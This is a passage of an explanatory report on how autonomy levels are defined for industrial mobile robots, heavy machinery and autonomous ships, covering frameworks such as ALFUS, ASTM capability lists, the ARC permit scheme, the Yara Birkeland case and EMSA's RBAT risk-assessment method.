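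The automatic fallback in Rødseth's 2018 version limits the harm from errors in either time. If the crew of the reference ship does not respond within 20 minutes, the ship might slow down or turn towards open water by itself. This protects the ship if the crew takes longer than expected, but the automation has to reserve enough time to reach the fallback state safely. If that takes another five minutes, the detection distance required with a sleeping crew increases from 12.5 to 15 nautical miles.

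## Autonomy levels proposed for industrial robots and heavy machines

In *A taxonomy for autonomy in industrial autonomous mobile robots*, Rødseth and Vagia (2020) define a group that includes automated guided vehicles, automated mining trucks and autonomous merchant ships. These machines differ in how they can handle problems, since a ship that needs help has to call for it early, while a warehouse robot can stop and wait. However, all have a clear commercial purpose, and people in a remote operations centre normally support them. Rødseth and Vagia infer that such machines are not fully autonomous, because they depend on people to varying degrees for some control and monitoring.

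Rødseth and colleagues (2018) also described industrial autonomous systems as valuable and capable of great damage if misused, which separates them from many research robots. A warehouse robot fits this description less well than a ship because it costs far less, although it can still hurt people. ASME's *Industrialized Mobile Robots Takeover the Factory Floor* mentions robots that pull up to 1,000 kilograms. The lower price also limits supervision, because a company with forty pallet carriers will not hire a supervisor for each one.

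The term "autonomous mobile robot" dates from the 1980s, but autonomy in these robots still has no common definition. Rødseth and Vagia therefore review the best-known definitions and develop a taxonomy as a shared basis for comparing them. The problem extends well beyond industry. In *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure*, Redfield (2021) found that classifications of robots and their tasks are deeply fragmented. This makes experiments hard to repeat, because researchers cannot state exactly how one robot, task or setting differs from another.

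Autonomy schemes differ on whether a harder job makes a machine more autonomous. In their 2018 scheme for ships, Rødseth and colleagues put the voyage phase, the automated functions, the complexity of the operation and the people on board in one group of factors. A second group contains the ship's technical capabilities, its crew on board or ashore, and its autonomy level. The level describes only how people and automation divide the work, so a ferry on a sheltered crossing and a ship in a crowded strait could have the same level.

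### Guided vehicles and mobile robots

Warehouse operators usually distinguish two kinds of driverless carrier. An automatic guided vehicle follows a fixed path, such as a wire in the floor, and stops if something is in the way. A mobile robot plans its own path. According to *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025), current mobile robots use laser scanners and cameras to detect obstacles and to build a map while locating themselves on it.

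The distinction matters to a buyer who often rearranges the shelves, but it describes only how the machines navigate, not everything about how people and machines divide control. A guided vehicle may run all night unsupervised, while a mobile robot may need a supervisor to approve each new route. Under the ISO definition, the guided vehicle would be autonomous if it were verified to run without help, but the mobile robot would not. Even for mobile robots, someone typically maps the building beforehand to create transport paths, according to Built In's *A Guide to Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMRs)*.

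A scale by Beer and colleagues, which Redfield includes in the review, covers more of the division of control. It records who senses, who plans and who acts:

| Level | Senses | Plans | Acts | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Human | Human | Human | |
| Teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | |
| Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | The robot avoids obstacles by reflex |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot | The human sets the goal and the plan |
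| Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | The human chooses among plans |
| Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The human monitors |
| Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot asks for help |
| Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot | The human sets only the goal |
| Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The human monitors and may override |
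| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | No human intervention |

A wire-guided vehicle is at the "batch processing" level because a person planned its path in advance. A mobile robot could be at any of several higher levels, depending on what its operator does.

The ten levels contain only seven different ways of dividing sensing, planning and acting between human and robot. Decision support and the two kinds of shared control divide them the same way and differ only in how the human becomes involved. Supervisory control is ranked above executive control, but it is not obviously more autonomous, because the human gives up planning but goes back to sensing. An operator who has to monitor the robot all day might consider it less autonomous.

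### The three axes of ALFUS

ALFUS includes the difficulty of the job, which Beer's scale leaves out. A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing it in 2003 for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, explain this choice with the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but which few people would call highly autonomous. They therefore score a machine on three axes, which are mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans.

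The table condenses their reference scores. The percentages show how much of the mission time a human spends interacting with the machine.

| Score | Mission | Environment | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1–3 | Tasks for one part of the vehicle | Static and simple, with low risk | Human decides and sets waypoints; 66–95% |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited replanning | Changing but simple | Human approves decisions; 36–65% |
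| 7–9 | Team tasks, with much replanning | Highly changeable, complex and possibly hostile | Machine informs human, who sets strategic goals; 6–35% |
| 10 | Missions for several teams, planned entirely as they go | Least margin for error and most uncertainty | Almost no human interaction |

In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" strictly means the score for human independence, and the other two scores give its context. The working group first used the term for the whole framework, which it later renamed "contextual autonomous capability". The original name survives in the acronym, which may be why people often describe ALFUS as a combined measure of autonomy.

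To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it down into tasks and subtasks, scores the lowest ones and combines the results. Some metrics, such as the share of mission time that needs a human, are easy to calculate. Environmental complexity is harder, and Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would be correct. On a flat, empty field every direction is correct, so the result is 1. If only two of eight directions lead towards the goal, it is 4, and if none does, it is infinite. The measure misses some difficulties. For example, a wide bridge and a narrow one may offer the same choices, so they add a separate grade for clearance, and would call a bridge only 5 per cent wider than the robot "highly restrictive".

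The method for combining scores was also unfinished. In an example for a planned software tool, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. The combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the same weights, the published method would give two perfect scores of 10 a combined score of 11, which is above the top of the scale. Huang and colleagues list the sum of the weights among their open questions.

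Even a correct average can mislead, because good planning software cannot make a sophisticated manoeuvre safe if the robot perceives its surroundings badly. Huang and colleagues accept that the lower of two scores may be the better guide in such cases.

The problem becomes worse if someone adds the three axes together. Take two machines with invented scores:

| Machine | Mission | Environment | Human independence | Sum |
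|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot in a team that people guide through a collapsed building | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Cart that circles a marked loop in an empty hall | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

The cart and the search robot both average 5, but neither could do the other's job. If a factory needs a robot that scores 5 on every axis, both machines have the required total, but the cart falls short by 3 on mission and 2 on environment, and the search robot by 4 on human independence. Huang and colleagues expect the risk of a mission to grow with such shortfalls, which the total does not show. They give their own example of three profiles that each add up to 15, and report a general consensus that a single number is too simple.

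The separate axes in ALFUS are more useful, but its measure of human independence still depends partly on the share of time that a robot needs help. A robot that needs help for 5 per cent of an eight-hour shift could need one planned session of 24 minutes or 24 one-minute emergencies. The emergencies would require someone to be ready throughout the shift, and ALFUS does not measure how quickly that person must respond.

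### Capability lists for guided vehicles

Twelve years after ALFUS, one of its developers co-wrote *A-UGV Capabilities* (Bostelman and Messina, 2019), a paper on factory vehicles. Committee F45 of the standards organisation ASTM defines an A-UGV as any "automatic, automated, or autonomous" ground vehicle that operates without a human operator. Starting from this definition, Bostelman and Messina asked what those three words meant to manufacturers and potential users, and recommended autonomy levels for each kind of vehicle.

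The committee's guide, ASTM's *Standard Guide for A-UGV Capabilities* (2020), is closer to a checklist. It has eleven categories:

- navigation to a goal along a pre-programmed route;
- navigation to a goal that the vehicle works out on site;
- localisation;
- docking, and whether it depends on fixed equipment;
- obstacle avoidance;
- changes in the vehicle's outline;
- changes in its load;
- behaviour when communication is poor;
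- behaviour when communication is lost;
- environmental conditions;
- the make-up of the fleet, including how vehicles receive tasks.

Each category contains several capabilities, and the user of the guide states whether the vehicle has each one. Manufacturers can use the guide to describe a product, and ASTM also intends it for buyers who want to specify what a task requires.

For a buyer, this checklist seems more useful than a level. A buyer can see from it that a vehicle finds its way around a warehouse but cannot dock without floor markers, and so will fail at a site that has none. However, the checklist does not rank vehicles. Counting the "yes" answers would repeat the mistake of adding up the ALFUS axes, since docking without markers may matter a great deal at one site and not at all at another. A "yes" also does not show how often the capability works.

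### Machines that dig as well as drive

The SAE levels, designed for cars, have another weakness when applied to diggers and loaders, which travel in order to move earth or rock. The levels describe driving but not the handling of material. *Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery* (2021) notes that the industry had no commonly accepted taxonomy and that companies were relying on their own adaptations of the SAE levels. The paper builds on those levels to propose a matrix with six levels of driving on one axis and six levels of manipulation on the other.

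The second dimension, manipulation, captures differences between machines that a car scale misses. Suppose a wheel loader in a quarry drives itself between a rock pile and a crusher and can stop safely whenever something goes wrong, but a remote operator fills the bucket with a joystick. By analogy with the SAE levels, the loader is at level 4 for driving and level 0 for manipulation. If the manufacturer adds a system that fills the bucket while the operator watches and corrects it, manipulation rises to level 2 and driving stays at level 4. A car scale would put both versions at level 4, although the operator's job has changed considerably.

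An excavator might have the opposite profile. It stands in one place for hours, digging a trench by itself, until a driver moves it to the next position. It would be at level 0 for driving and level 4 for manipulation, and there is no sensible way to say whether it is more autonomous than the first loader. The matrix has 36 cells, which form 630 pairs. In 225 of these, more than a third, one machine is ahead in driving and the other in manipulation, so neither can be ranked above the other.

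The two dimensions are also less separate in practice than in the matrix. A wheel loader fills its bucket partly by driving into the pile, so the wheels and the bucket have to work together. If automation controls the bucket and a person controls the wheels, it is hard to say which of them is loading. The same problem arises with rudder and engine in the Rhine Commission's levels. Stopping is usually a safe enough fallback for a slow vehicle on level ground, but a loader that stops with two tonnes of rock in a raised bucket may still have to lower it.

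Some jobs need more than one machine. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) gives the example of an automated digger that loads gravel into an automated truck, which takes it away. The digger has to determine where the truck is and when to stop loading. Each machine could have a high autonomy level for its own work and still be unable to work with the other, so the taxonomy covers cooperative and collaborative vehicles as well as individual ones.

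### Levels as permission

Companies have continued to use single scales. ABB's *Autonomous systems* looks back on the scale from 0 to 5, inspired by self-driving cars, that the engineering company introduced for industry in 2018. ABB expected autonomy to appear first in machines that resemble cars, including mobile robots, mining vehicles, ships and cranes. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (2025) also uses levels from 0 to 5 for industrial systems. It describes fully autonomous systems as largely unrealised, partly because existing automation often cannot adapt to unforeseen events.

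A proposal from September 2026 uses levels differently. *ARC* (2026), short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, is a scheme for deciding what a robot may do. It has six autonomy levels:

- A0, teleoperated;
- A1, assisted execution;
- A2, supervised task autonomy;
- A3, conditional autonomy;
- A4, limited high autonomy;
- A5, open autonomy.

A robot also receives a contact class, from C0 to C3, based on the closest human contact its task requires. Its environment class is E0 for a controlled industrial site, E1 for a certified institution or E2 for a private household.

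The classes restrict one another. *ARC* caps autonomy in the two highest contact classes, on the grounds that a robot giving physical assistance cannot reliably understand the situation without live human oversight. Evidence from an easier environment does not count in a harder one, so a robot with a perfect record in a hospital must build a new record in people's homes. No robot can qualify for A5, because there is not yet enough evidence to support operation without supervision or limits.

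An *ARC* level is therefore a permit, whereas an SAE level describes a design. If a robot stops meeting the conditions of its permit, the permit lapses and the robot automatically drops one autonomy level. This is sensible, since a manager under pressure might otherwise postpone the downgrade. But if A3 works like SAE's Level 3, a robot that drops from A4 needs a person on standby, and a site that had planned for A4 may not employ one.

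Rating environment and contact separately from autonomy also avoids the misleading total scores that ALFUS can lead to. But the three environment classes are broad. An empty storeroom and a loading dock full of forklifts could both be E0, and evidence from the storeroom would be of little use in judging safety at the dock.

### Placing the reference robot

The table shows the autonomy level of the reference robot, the pallet carrier that calls a remote operator when something blocks its way. The robot is assumed to work in an ordinary warehouse and to need the operator for about 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

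| Scale | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues | Shared control, robot initiative | The robot asks for help |
| ALFUS, mission | 4–6 | It carries out tasks for one vehicle and replans to a limited extent |
| ALFUS, environment | 4–6 | People and pallets move, but the floor is flat and the layout familiar |
| ALFUS, human independence | 7–9, or 10 by time alone | It informs a human when blocked, but needs one only 2.5% of the time |
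| ASTM | No level | It works out routes on site; answers on docking and lost communication need further facts |
| Heavy-machinery matrix | Driving 4; manipulation 0 to 4 | It drives unaided within one warehouse; manipulation depends on how pallets get on and off |
| ARC | Probably A4, with C0 and E0 | It works within limits at an industrial site, and its task requires no human contact |

The first description does not specify the robot's manipulation level. Manipulation is at level 0 if a forklift driver puts the pallet on the robot, and at level 4 if the robot lifts pallets itself and can safely deal with a crooked one. The two robots could look identical while moving.

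Human independence has two possible scores for a different reason. Huang and colleagues combine the time a human spends with the kind of help the human gives, and for this robot the two measures lead to different scores. The kind of help seems the better guide here, because a robot that blocks an aisle until someone answers depends on people, even if this seldom happens.

### When fleet software makes the decisions

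All these placements assume that the robot makes its own decisions, but in many warehouses a central computer makes some of them. *Planning and control of autonomous mobile robots for intralogistics* (2021) describes guided vehicle systems in which a central unit handles scheduling, routing and dispatching. The 2025 paper on infrastructure defines mobile robots by decentralised decisions and onboard navigation, but in practice fleet software can also direct robots that can navigate by themselves.

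In one warehouse, the reference robot might receive a destination and find its own way. In another, a server might plan the routes of all forty robots, reserve a stretch of aisle for each and control when each one moves. The second arrangement may work better, because the server can prevent two robots from meeting in an aisle too narrow for both. People do no more of the work in the second warehouse, but the robot there only follows a route, much like a guided vehicle following a wire.

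The second warehouse is hard to place on Beer's scale because the scale divides planning between "human" and "robot", and the server is neither. ALFUS has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a machine's "own ability" to sense, plan and act, but their score for human independence depends only on how much people do. Moving the planning to a server therefore reduces the robot's own ability without changing that score.

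The framework can handle this case because it allows for a "logical" unmanned system, which has no body, such as the software that manages a flexible factory. The whole factory can also count as one unmanned system. An evaluator could therefore score the fleet as a whole and then each robot without its server. The fleet might get a high score in both warehouses, but the reference robot might keep its own high score only in the first.

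Sensors raise the same question. According to *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, a robot's own scanners have limited range and cannot see past a stack of pallets, and moving objects interfere with its map. Ceiling cameras could cover the blind spots, but a robot that relied on them to cross a junction would depend on outside equipment for part of its sensing as well as its planning.

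A warehouse manager also cannot tell from a single robot's autonomy level how much human help a fleet will need or how delays may spread. Each robot in the example needs 12 minutes of help per shift, or 2.5 per cent of its time, so forty robots need 480 minutes, the operator's entire shift. Two robots will sometimes call at once, and one will have to wait. If the waiting robot has already stopped, the delay usually blocks an aisle, whereas a late answer to a ship under constrained autonomy could lead to a collision. The blocked aisle may then hold up other robots and generate more calls.

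Disconnecting the server is a practical way to find out whether the robots or the server make the decisions. A robot that plans its own route can finish its delivery, or at least move out of the way, but one that depends on the server for its route may have to stop where it is, as may the other thirty-nine in the fleet. A buyer could identify this difference before a purchase by reading the answers for ASTM's lost communication and fleet task assignment categories together.

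## The container ship Yara Birkeland

*Yara Birkeland* is an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory at Herøya in southern Norway to the export port of Brevik, a trip of about an hour. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, and its main technology supplier, Kongsberg, have promoted it since 2017 as the world's first fully electric and autonomous container ship. In August 2026 Kasimatis of DNV described it in much the same way, but added that it had been operating under human supervision since 2022. The ship can be both autonomous and supervised because people have used "autonomous" for what its equipment should eventually do, what it has done in tests, and what it is allowed to do without a crew.

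### From announcement to service

Under the first schedule, which Kongsberg published in 2017, the ship would sail with a crew from late 2018, switch to remote operation in 2019 and be capable of fully autonomous operation from 2020. According to Maritime Business World, the partners had already postponed full autonomy to 2022 when the pandemic interrupted the project. A Romanian yard launched the hull in February 2020, and a yard in Brevik fitted it out. Ship & Boat International's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* (2024) dates the delivery to 2021, but the logistics company DFDS was already testing loading and unloading the ship in December 2020.

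After the maiden voyage in November 2021, Kongsberg announced a two-year test period that would end with certification as an autonomous ship. Commercial service started in spring 2022 with a crew of five. In March 2023 the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision. The BBC's *Crewless container ships appear on the horizon* reported that year that the crew would shrink to two by December and, if all went well, to none two years later. In 2024 Kongsberg was aiming for crewless sailing in 2025, while Yara expected the trial to be nearly complete by early 2026.

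At each of these points, crewless sailing was expected to be one to three years away, but it had still not begun in June 2026. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the next goal at that time was to get approval to move the navigator ashore, and after that the captain.

### Who runs each function

The table shows who or what performs the ship's main functions. Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg and the shipping company Wilhelmsen, runs the remote operations centre in Horten, more than 80 kilometres from the ship.

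| Function | Who or what acts | Who supervises, and from where | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation between the quays | Automation | Navigator on board; Horten also monitors the ship and can take over | 2024 |
| Docking | Automation | Navigator on board | 2024 |
| Mooring | People, by hand | Not applicable | 2024 |
| Cargo handling at Herøya | A gantry crane | Crane operators in a control room on the quay | Early in service |
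| Machinery | Automated systems | Chief engineer in Horten, who also oversees two other ships | June 2026 |

The first row needs a qualification because in 2024 the automation could leave the quay, sail to Brevik and dock there, but Yara had not yet started testing the system that chooses a course in response to other ships, obstacles and weather. The navigator presumably still had to deal with traffic. By analogy with the Rhine Commission's scale, the ship would be at level 2, where a system controls the rudder and engine while the boatmaster watches and responds. It would reach level 3 only once the untested system could avoid collisions by itself, with the navigator ready to step in when prompted or if the system failed.

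In 2024, Kongsberg described robot arms that tie up and release the ship autonomously, but Yara reported the same year that people still did this by hand while the company tested the arms. Yara's account is probably the better guide to daily practice because it separates the functions in use from those under test, whereas Kongsberg seems to describe what the arms are intended to do.

The original plan depended on a crane that is not part of the ship. When the trial began, The Maritime Executive reported that navigation and the loading and unloading of containers would both be fully autonomous by the end. Herøya Industripark's *Yara's digital crane operators round milestones, 1,000 containers loaded* describes operators who monitor and control the loading from the quay, with full automation to follow later. A ship that sails itself to a port still needs something there to moor it, charge its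 batteries and unload its containers, so Rødseth and colleagues suggested that the "S" in MASS should stand for "system".

The operation of the machinery has changed the most. In 2022 the chief engineer, Bjørnar Flaa, worked on board and made the usual checks alone, he told Wilhelmsen's *In Conversation with the Chief Engineer for Yara Birkeland*. Now an engineer in Horten can monitor and control the power supply, ballast water and deck machinery of three ships. The screens normally show a summary of all three, and the engineer can switch to a detailed view of one when it has a problem. Massterly sends engineers to the ship when something needs fixing.

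### What the Norwegian Maritime Authority has approved

A year after its loading test, DFDS tested the ship's stability at sea and made some adjustments. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, the ship's flag administration, then gave the ship its first approval for operation. This approval had little to do with autonomy, because the tests were evidence that the ship could carry containers safely, but not that it could avoid a pleasure boat without a navigator.

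The authority relies on the crew as a safeguard when companies test automation. Nils Haktor Bua, who heads its section for new maritime technology, explains in The Autonomy Journals' *The Regulatory Roadmap for Autonomous Ships* that companies may test a system with people on board if those people know how to handle it and what to watch for. The supervised voyage of March 2023 fits this policy. It needed much less proof of reliability than a voyage without a navigator would, because somebody could step in.

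An owner who wants to remove that safeguard has to supply more evidence. The Norwegian circular that Rødseth and colleagues reviewed requires a risk analysis and a "concept of operations", which describes the conditions and area in which the ship will sail, what it will do there, its functions, and how people and automation divide responsibility for them. The owner has to update the concept of operations if the area changes. Permission to sail empty between Herøya and Brevik would therefore not automatically cover the longer trip to Larvik in the 2017 plan.

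Only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore so far. DNV considered this a natural first step because automation already does much of the work in an engine room. In June 2024 it gave Kongsberg Maritime an approval in principle, an early finding that a concept can probably meet the rules. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority were then to oversee tests with the master and the navigator still on board. Kongsberg Maritime expected full approval by the end of 2024, but it took longer. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the approval for one ship to July 2025 and for two ships to October 2025, but does not name the body that granted them. In February 2026 a trial began with three ships, *Yara Birkeland* and two electric freight vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*, which cross the Oslofjord for the grocery wholesaler ASKO.

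SINTEF reported that by June 2026 three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board. *Yara Birkeland*'s crew had fallen from five at the start to three by 2024, and without the engineer it is presumably two, the master and the navigator. *Marit* also had two people on board while it awaited final approval.

The remaining two jobs are harder to move because they include keeping a lookout and commanding the ship. Roger Holm, Massterly's chief operating officer, outlined a plan for them in *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*. Automation would replace the lookout and the helmsman, an operator ashore would replace the officer of the watch, and a supervisor of three operators would replace the master. Every ship would have a responsible person, but that person might be responsible for several ships at once.

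Yara and the authority explain the delay differently. In 2024 Yara blamed "regulatory issues" for the crew's continued presence, and its interface manager for the ship, Knut Midtsian, complained that no regulations existed. Bua doubts that the rules are the biggest obstacle. The authority has often told companies they may test a system with people on board, but no test followed, so Bua wonders whether the technology is ready. Yara's account partly supports this doubt. Midtsian also said that robust technical solutions had taken longer than expected, and even if the rules had allowed the ship to sail without a crew in 2024, nobody would have been on board to help with the mooring.

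The ship's record up to then would not have settled the matter either. It had completed 175 voyages by spring 2024. Even if automation had handled all of them without help, which Yara does not claim, the true share of voyages that need help could still be as high as 1.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At two and a half voyages a week, a ship with no crew aboard might then need help from Horten about twice a year, in waters that Ship & Boat International describes as crowded with commercial vessels and pleasure craft.

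### The scale behind "level four"

Kongsberg's 2024 description puts *Yara Birkeland* at "level four, the current maximum" on "the autonomy scale", but does not name the scale. IMO's degrees and Bureau Veritas's degrees of automation both end at four, so the description could refer to either. The SAE and Rhine scales go up to five, and the Lloyd's Register scale goes up to six. Level four would be the "current maximum" on those scales only if the phrase means the highest level any ship has reached.

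The Yara Birkeland did not reach level four on either of the two likelier scales when it sailed in 2024. It was at IMO's degree one, because automation did much of the work while seafarers on board were ready to take control. On Bureau Veritas's scale, it was at A3 at most, because A4 means operating without supervision.

Kongsberg was probably rating the ship's design, and added that the ship was still in its test period and that regulations would have to change. SAE also assigns levels by design, so a prototype car with a Level 4 feature keeps that level while a test driver supervises it. ISO's definition is stricter because it also requires verification. The ship's navigation did not yet meet that definition in 2024, because the traffic system was still untested. Neither definition covers legal permission, so even if engineers verified every system on board, a treaty might still require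 the ship to carry an officer on the bridge.

Specialists also mix these meanings. Maritime Risk International's *Autonomous shipping already in use* reports that Rødseth, whose work shaped the ISO definition, called *Yara Birkeland* "semi-autonomous" in one sentence and "actually autonomous" in the next, then added that it had a crew of three. Bua tries to say "automatic", "unmanned" or "remote control" instead of "autonomous". These terms are more useful to a regulator because each can apply to a single function, and an inspector can check whether it applies.

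### An empty ship under remote control

*Reach Remote 1* is a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed using an underwater robot. It has less automation than *Yara Birkeland* but sails with nobody on board. The two ships are easy to compare because Massterly manages both from Horten and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversees both.

The smaller vessel, *Reach Remote 1*, started work in April 2025 with a support vessel nearby from which people could watch it, Riviera reported. According to Kongsberg, the authority required extensive reporting and risk assessments before allowing it to sail without this escort. Kongsberg lists the first solo departure, from Kristiansund, among the achievements of 2025.

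| | *Yara Birkeland* | *Reach Remote 1* |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to | Sail by itself without a crew | Sail under remote control without a crew |
| Tested | Sailing and docking by itself, with a navigator on board | Working under remote control, at first with an escort |
| Permitted without people on board | No voyages; only the chief engineer has moved ashore | Voyages under remote control, without an escort |
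| People on board in 2026 | Presumably two | None |

*Reach Remote 1* is at degree three by IMO's definitions, because operators control it from another location and it has no seafarers on board. If Kongsberg's "level four" is IMO's degree four, *Yara Birkeland* would be at a higher degree than *Reach Remote 1* even though it still needs a crew.

Both vessels began their trials with people close enough to see what was happening, on the bridge of *Yara Birkeland* and on the escort vessel for *Reach Remote 1*. The authority has removed this safeguard only for the vessel whose operator satisfied it about the risks.

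*Reach Remote 1* is less than a third as long as *Yara Birkeland*, carries no containers and does not shuttle between two quays in a busy fjord. Its operators also control it directly, whereas Massterly wants one team to supervise several cargo ships that mostly sail themselves. Any of these differences could have made the risk easier to accept, so the comparison does not show why *Reach Remote 1* got permission first. The two ships show that a more automated ship is not necessarily closer to sailing without a crew, but they do not establish that regulators generally find remote control easier to approve.

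## Assessing risk function by function: the EMSA method

A level of autonomy is a poor starting point for risk assessments like those for *Reach Remote 1*, because it describes who is in control but not what can go wrong or how badly.

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022) examines two ship concepts, a fleet of three short-sea cargo vessels and a fleet of ten small passenger ferries that run between Aker brygge, on Oslo's waterfront, and the island of Hovedøya. Because all the vessels are autonomous and uncrewed, with operators supervising from ashore, a typical scale would put both concepts at the same level, but their risks differ. If a fire breaks out, the ferry has passengers on board and no crew to lead them to safety, while the cargo vessel has nobody to evacuate. The ferry is also more likely to meet kayaks and pleasure boats.

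The level does not show how good the fallback is either. Both vessels might respond to a failure by stopping, which is fairly safe in open water but could leave a ferry in the path of other boats. The level also does not show how functions depend on each other. A power failure could disable the propulsion, sensors and link to shore at once, however autonomous each was.

DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for EMSA between August 2020 and December 2024. Because there were no specific rules for autonomous ships, each flag administration had to approve them as alternative designs and might set a different safety standard. RBAT is meant to help administrations judge whether a new use of automation or remote control is at least as safe as conventional shipping.

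### Roles instead of levels

DNV's team first reviewed how the classification societies and other industries describe automation. In the resulting report, EMSA preferred the word "automation" to "autonomy" because most of the technology that RBAT would assess was likely to be a small step beyond existing automation, and because it was hard to say where advanced automation ended and autonomy began. "Autonomy" would also have been too narrow, because many of the risks come from people and automation working together.

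The team recorded who performs, supports or supervises each function instead of giving the function a level. They did this separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In their example of a ship manoeuvring in harbour, the navigation system detects other vessels on its own, but an operator supports it when it calculates the arrival time, a difference that a single level for "navigation" would not show.

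*RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) changed the method so that analysts name a supervisor for each safeguard instead of for each task. This makes sense because the same person may be well placed to notice one failure but unable to notice another.

### From the voyage to an unsafe condition

*RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of the method in 19 steps. It begins with the purpose of the voyage and breaks it down into tasks. The table applies the first ten steps to collision avoidance on the reference ship at night, when the crew is asleep and the radar fails. All ratings for the reference ship in this section are illustrative.

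| Item | Entry for the reference ship |
|---|---|
| Mission | Carry containers safely and on time between two ports |
| Mission phase and operation | Transit; navigate along the coast |
| Control function | Avoid collisions and groundings |
| Control action | Detect other vessels |
| Performing agent | The situation awareness system, which includes the radar |
| Other systems needed | Power supply |
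| Unsafe condition | "Not provided": the system does not detect a vessel ahead |
| Cause | The radar fails because of a hardware or software fault |
| Enabling condition | Ship traffic, with high exposure |
| Operational restriction | None |
| Worst outcome | Collision with several deaths; severity "catastrophic" |

Analysts keep dividing a function until one person or one computer system is responsible for each part. If they stop too early, they assign the whole function the risk of its most critical part. Navigation might then look unacceptable even though its only serious weakness is in detecting small boats.

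To find unsafe conditions, analysts apply eight guidewords to each control action. The system might fail to provide the action, provide it when it isn't needed, or provide something unfit for the purpose. It might act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, do too much or too little, stop too soon, or continue too long. The system that receives a command might also reject it. There are six types of cause, including hardware faults, operator errors and sabotage, which gives 8 × 6 = 48 combinations for every function. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore allow analysts to merge scenarios that have the same consequences and safeguards.

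RBAT classes the radar failure as a cause, although most people would call it a hazard. The failure leads to a collision only if another vessel is present, which is the enabling condition. Exposure to an enabling condition is low if it lasts for less than 1 per cent of the operating time, medium from 1 to 10 per cent, and high above that. The table assumes that other vessels are close enough to pose a collision risk for one hour of an eight-hour night, or 12.5 per cent, so the exposure is high. At half an hour, it would be medium.

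The method also has a frequency scale, where anything that happens on more than one voyage in ten is high. A ship that meets traffic for half an hour every night could therefore be rated medium or high, depending on whether the analyst treats traffic as a lasting condition or as an event.

Severity is the worst credible outcome if every safeguard fails, but analysts take restrictions such as speed limits into account. In one example, a port speed limit of 5 knots reduces the worst outcome of a collision between ships from deaths to injuries. A collision with a rowing boat remains catastrophic even at that speed. Small craft may also not show up on radar, which leaves fewer ways to avoid them. A collision with a kayak can therefore be a greater remaining risk than one with another ship, even though it threatens fewer people and the ship meets kayaks less often.

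### Rating risk without failure statistics

Risk assessments usually combine the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers can use records of many similar parts to estimate how often a pump or a circuit board fails, but they cannot do the same for a programming error or a missing requirement. Such a fault is present from the first day and stays hidden until particular circumstances trigger it. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that the experts who developed RBAT concluded that probabilities were unsuitable for these faults.

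RBAT therefore assumes that the failure happens. The risk depends on the exposure, the severity and how well the ship can prevent an accident after the failure. Analysts rate the safeguards on a six-step scale:

- **Low:** the system has little or no ability to handle its own faults.
- **Moderate:** the system can handle single hardware failures and some software faults by itself.
- **Medium:** one independent measure can prevent the accident, whatever caused the failure.
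- **High, very high and extremely high:** two, three and four such measures are available.

Analysts then use a risk matrix for each level of exposure to rate the risk as high, medium or low. The owner must reduce a high risk regardless of cost, and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a medium risk, analysts also compare the ship with a conventional ship that has a normal crew and suffers the same failure. If the two cases are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

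Counting safeguards avoids invented failure rates, but the count is a rough substitute for their quality. Each safeguard that qualifies normally raises the rating by one step, whether it would work nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand. Kvinnesland and colleagues allow exceptions if there is good evidence. For example, an emergency stop that meets a demanding machinery standard can count for two steps, and analysts can use yearly probabilities for events that do not involve software.

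The matrices also need justification. In *A methodology to define risk matrices*, Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues warn that arbitrary ratings can mislead designers, and that maritime rules give no guidance on choosing them. Their method derives the matrix from the risk of death that is acceptable for an individual and for society. When they applied it to a crewless inland vessel, accounting for the risk to society made the ratings stricter than in earlier studies.

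They also point out that official risk criteria typically apply to a ship's total risk and cannot be used for a single failure. RBAT has the opposite limitation because it rates each scenario separately. A ship with fifty medium risks could be much more dangerous than a ship with five, but the individual ratings would not show this.

### Which safeguards count on the reference ship

A safeguard must suit the situation, be available and still work after the failure. It must also be independent of the failed system and of the other safeguards. If it relies on people, they need enough information and time to act. Four possible safeguards for the reference ship show how strict these conditions are.

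The ship has a second radar and software that checks both. This setup protects the ship if one radar breaks, but both radars run the same software and could fail in the same way. By itself, the setup gets a moderate rating.

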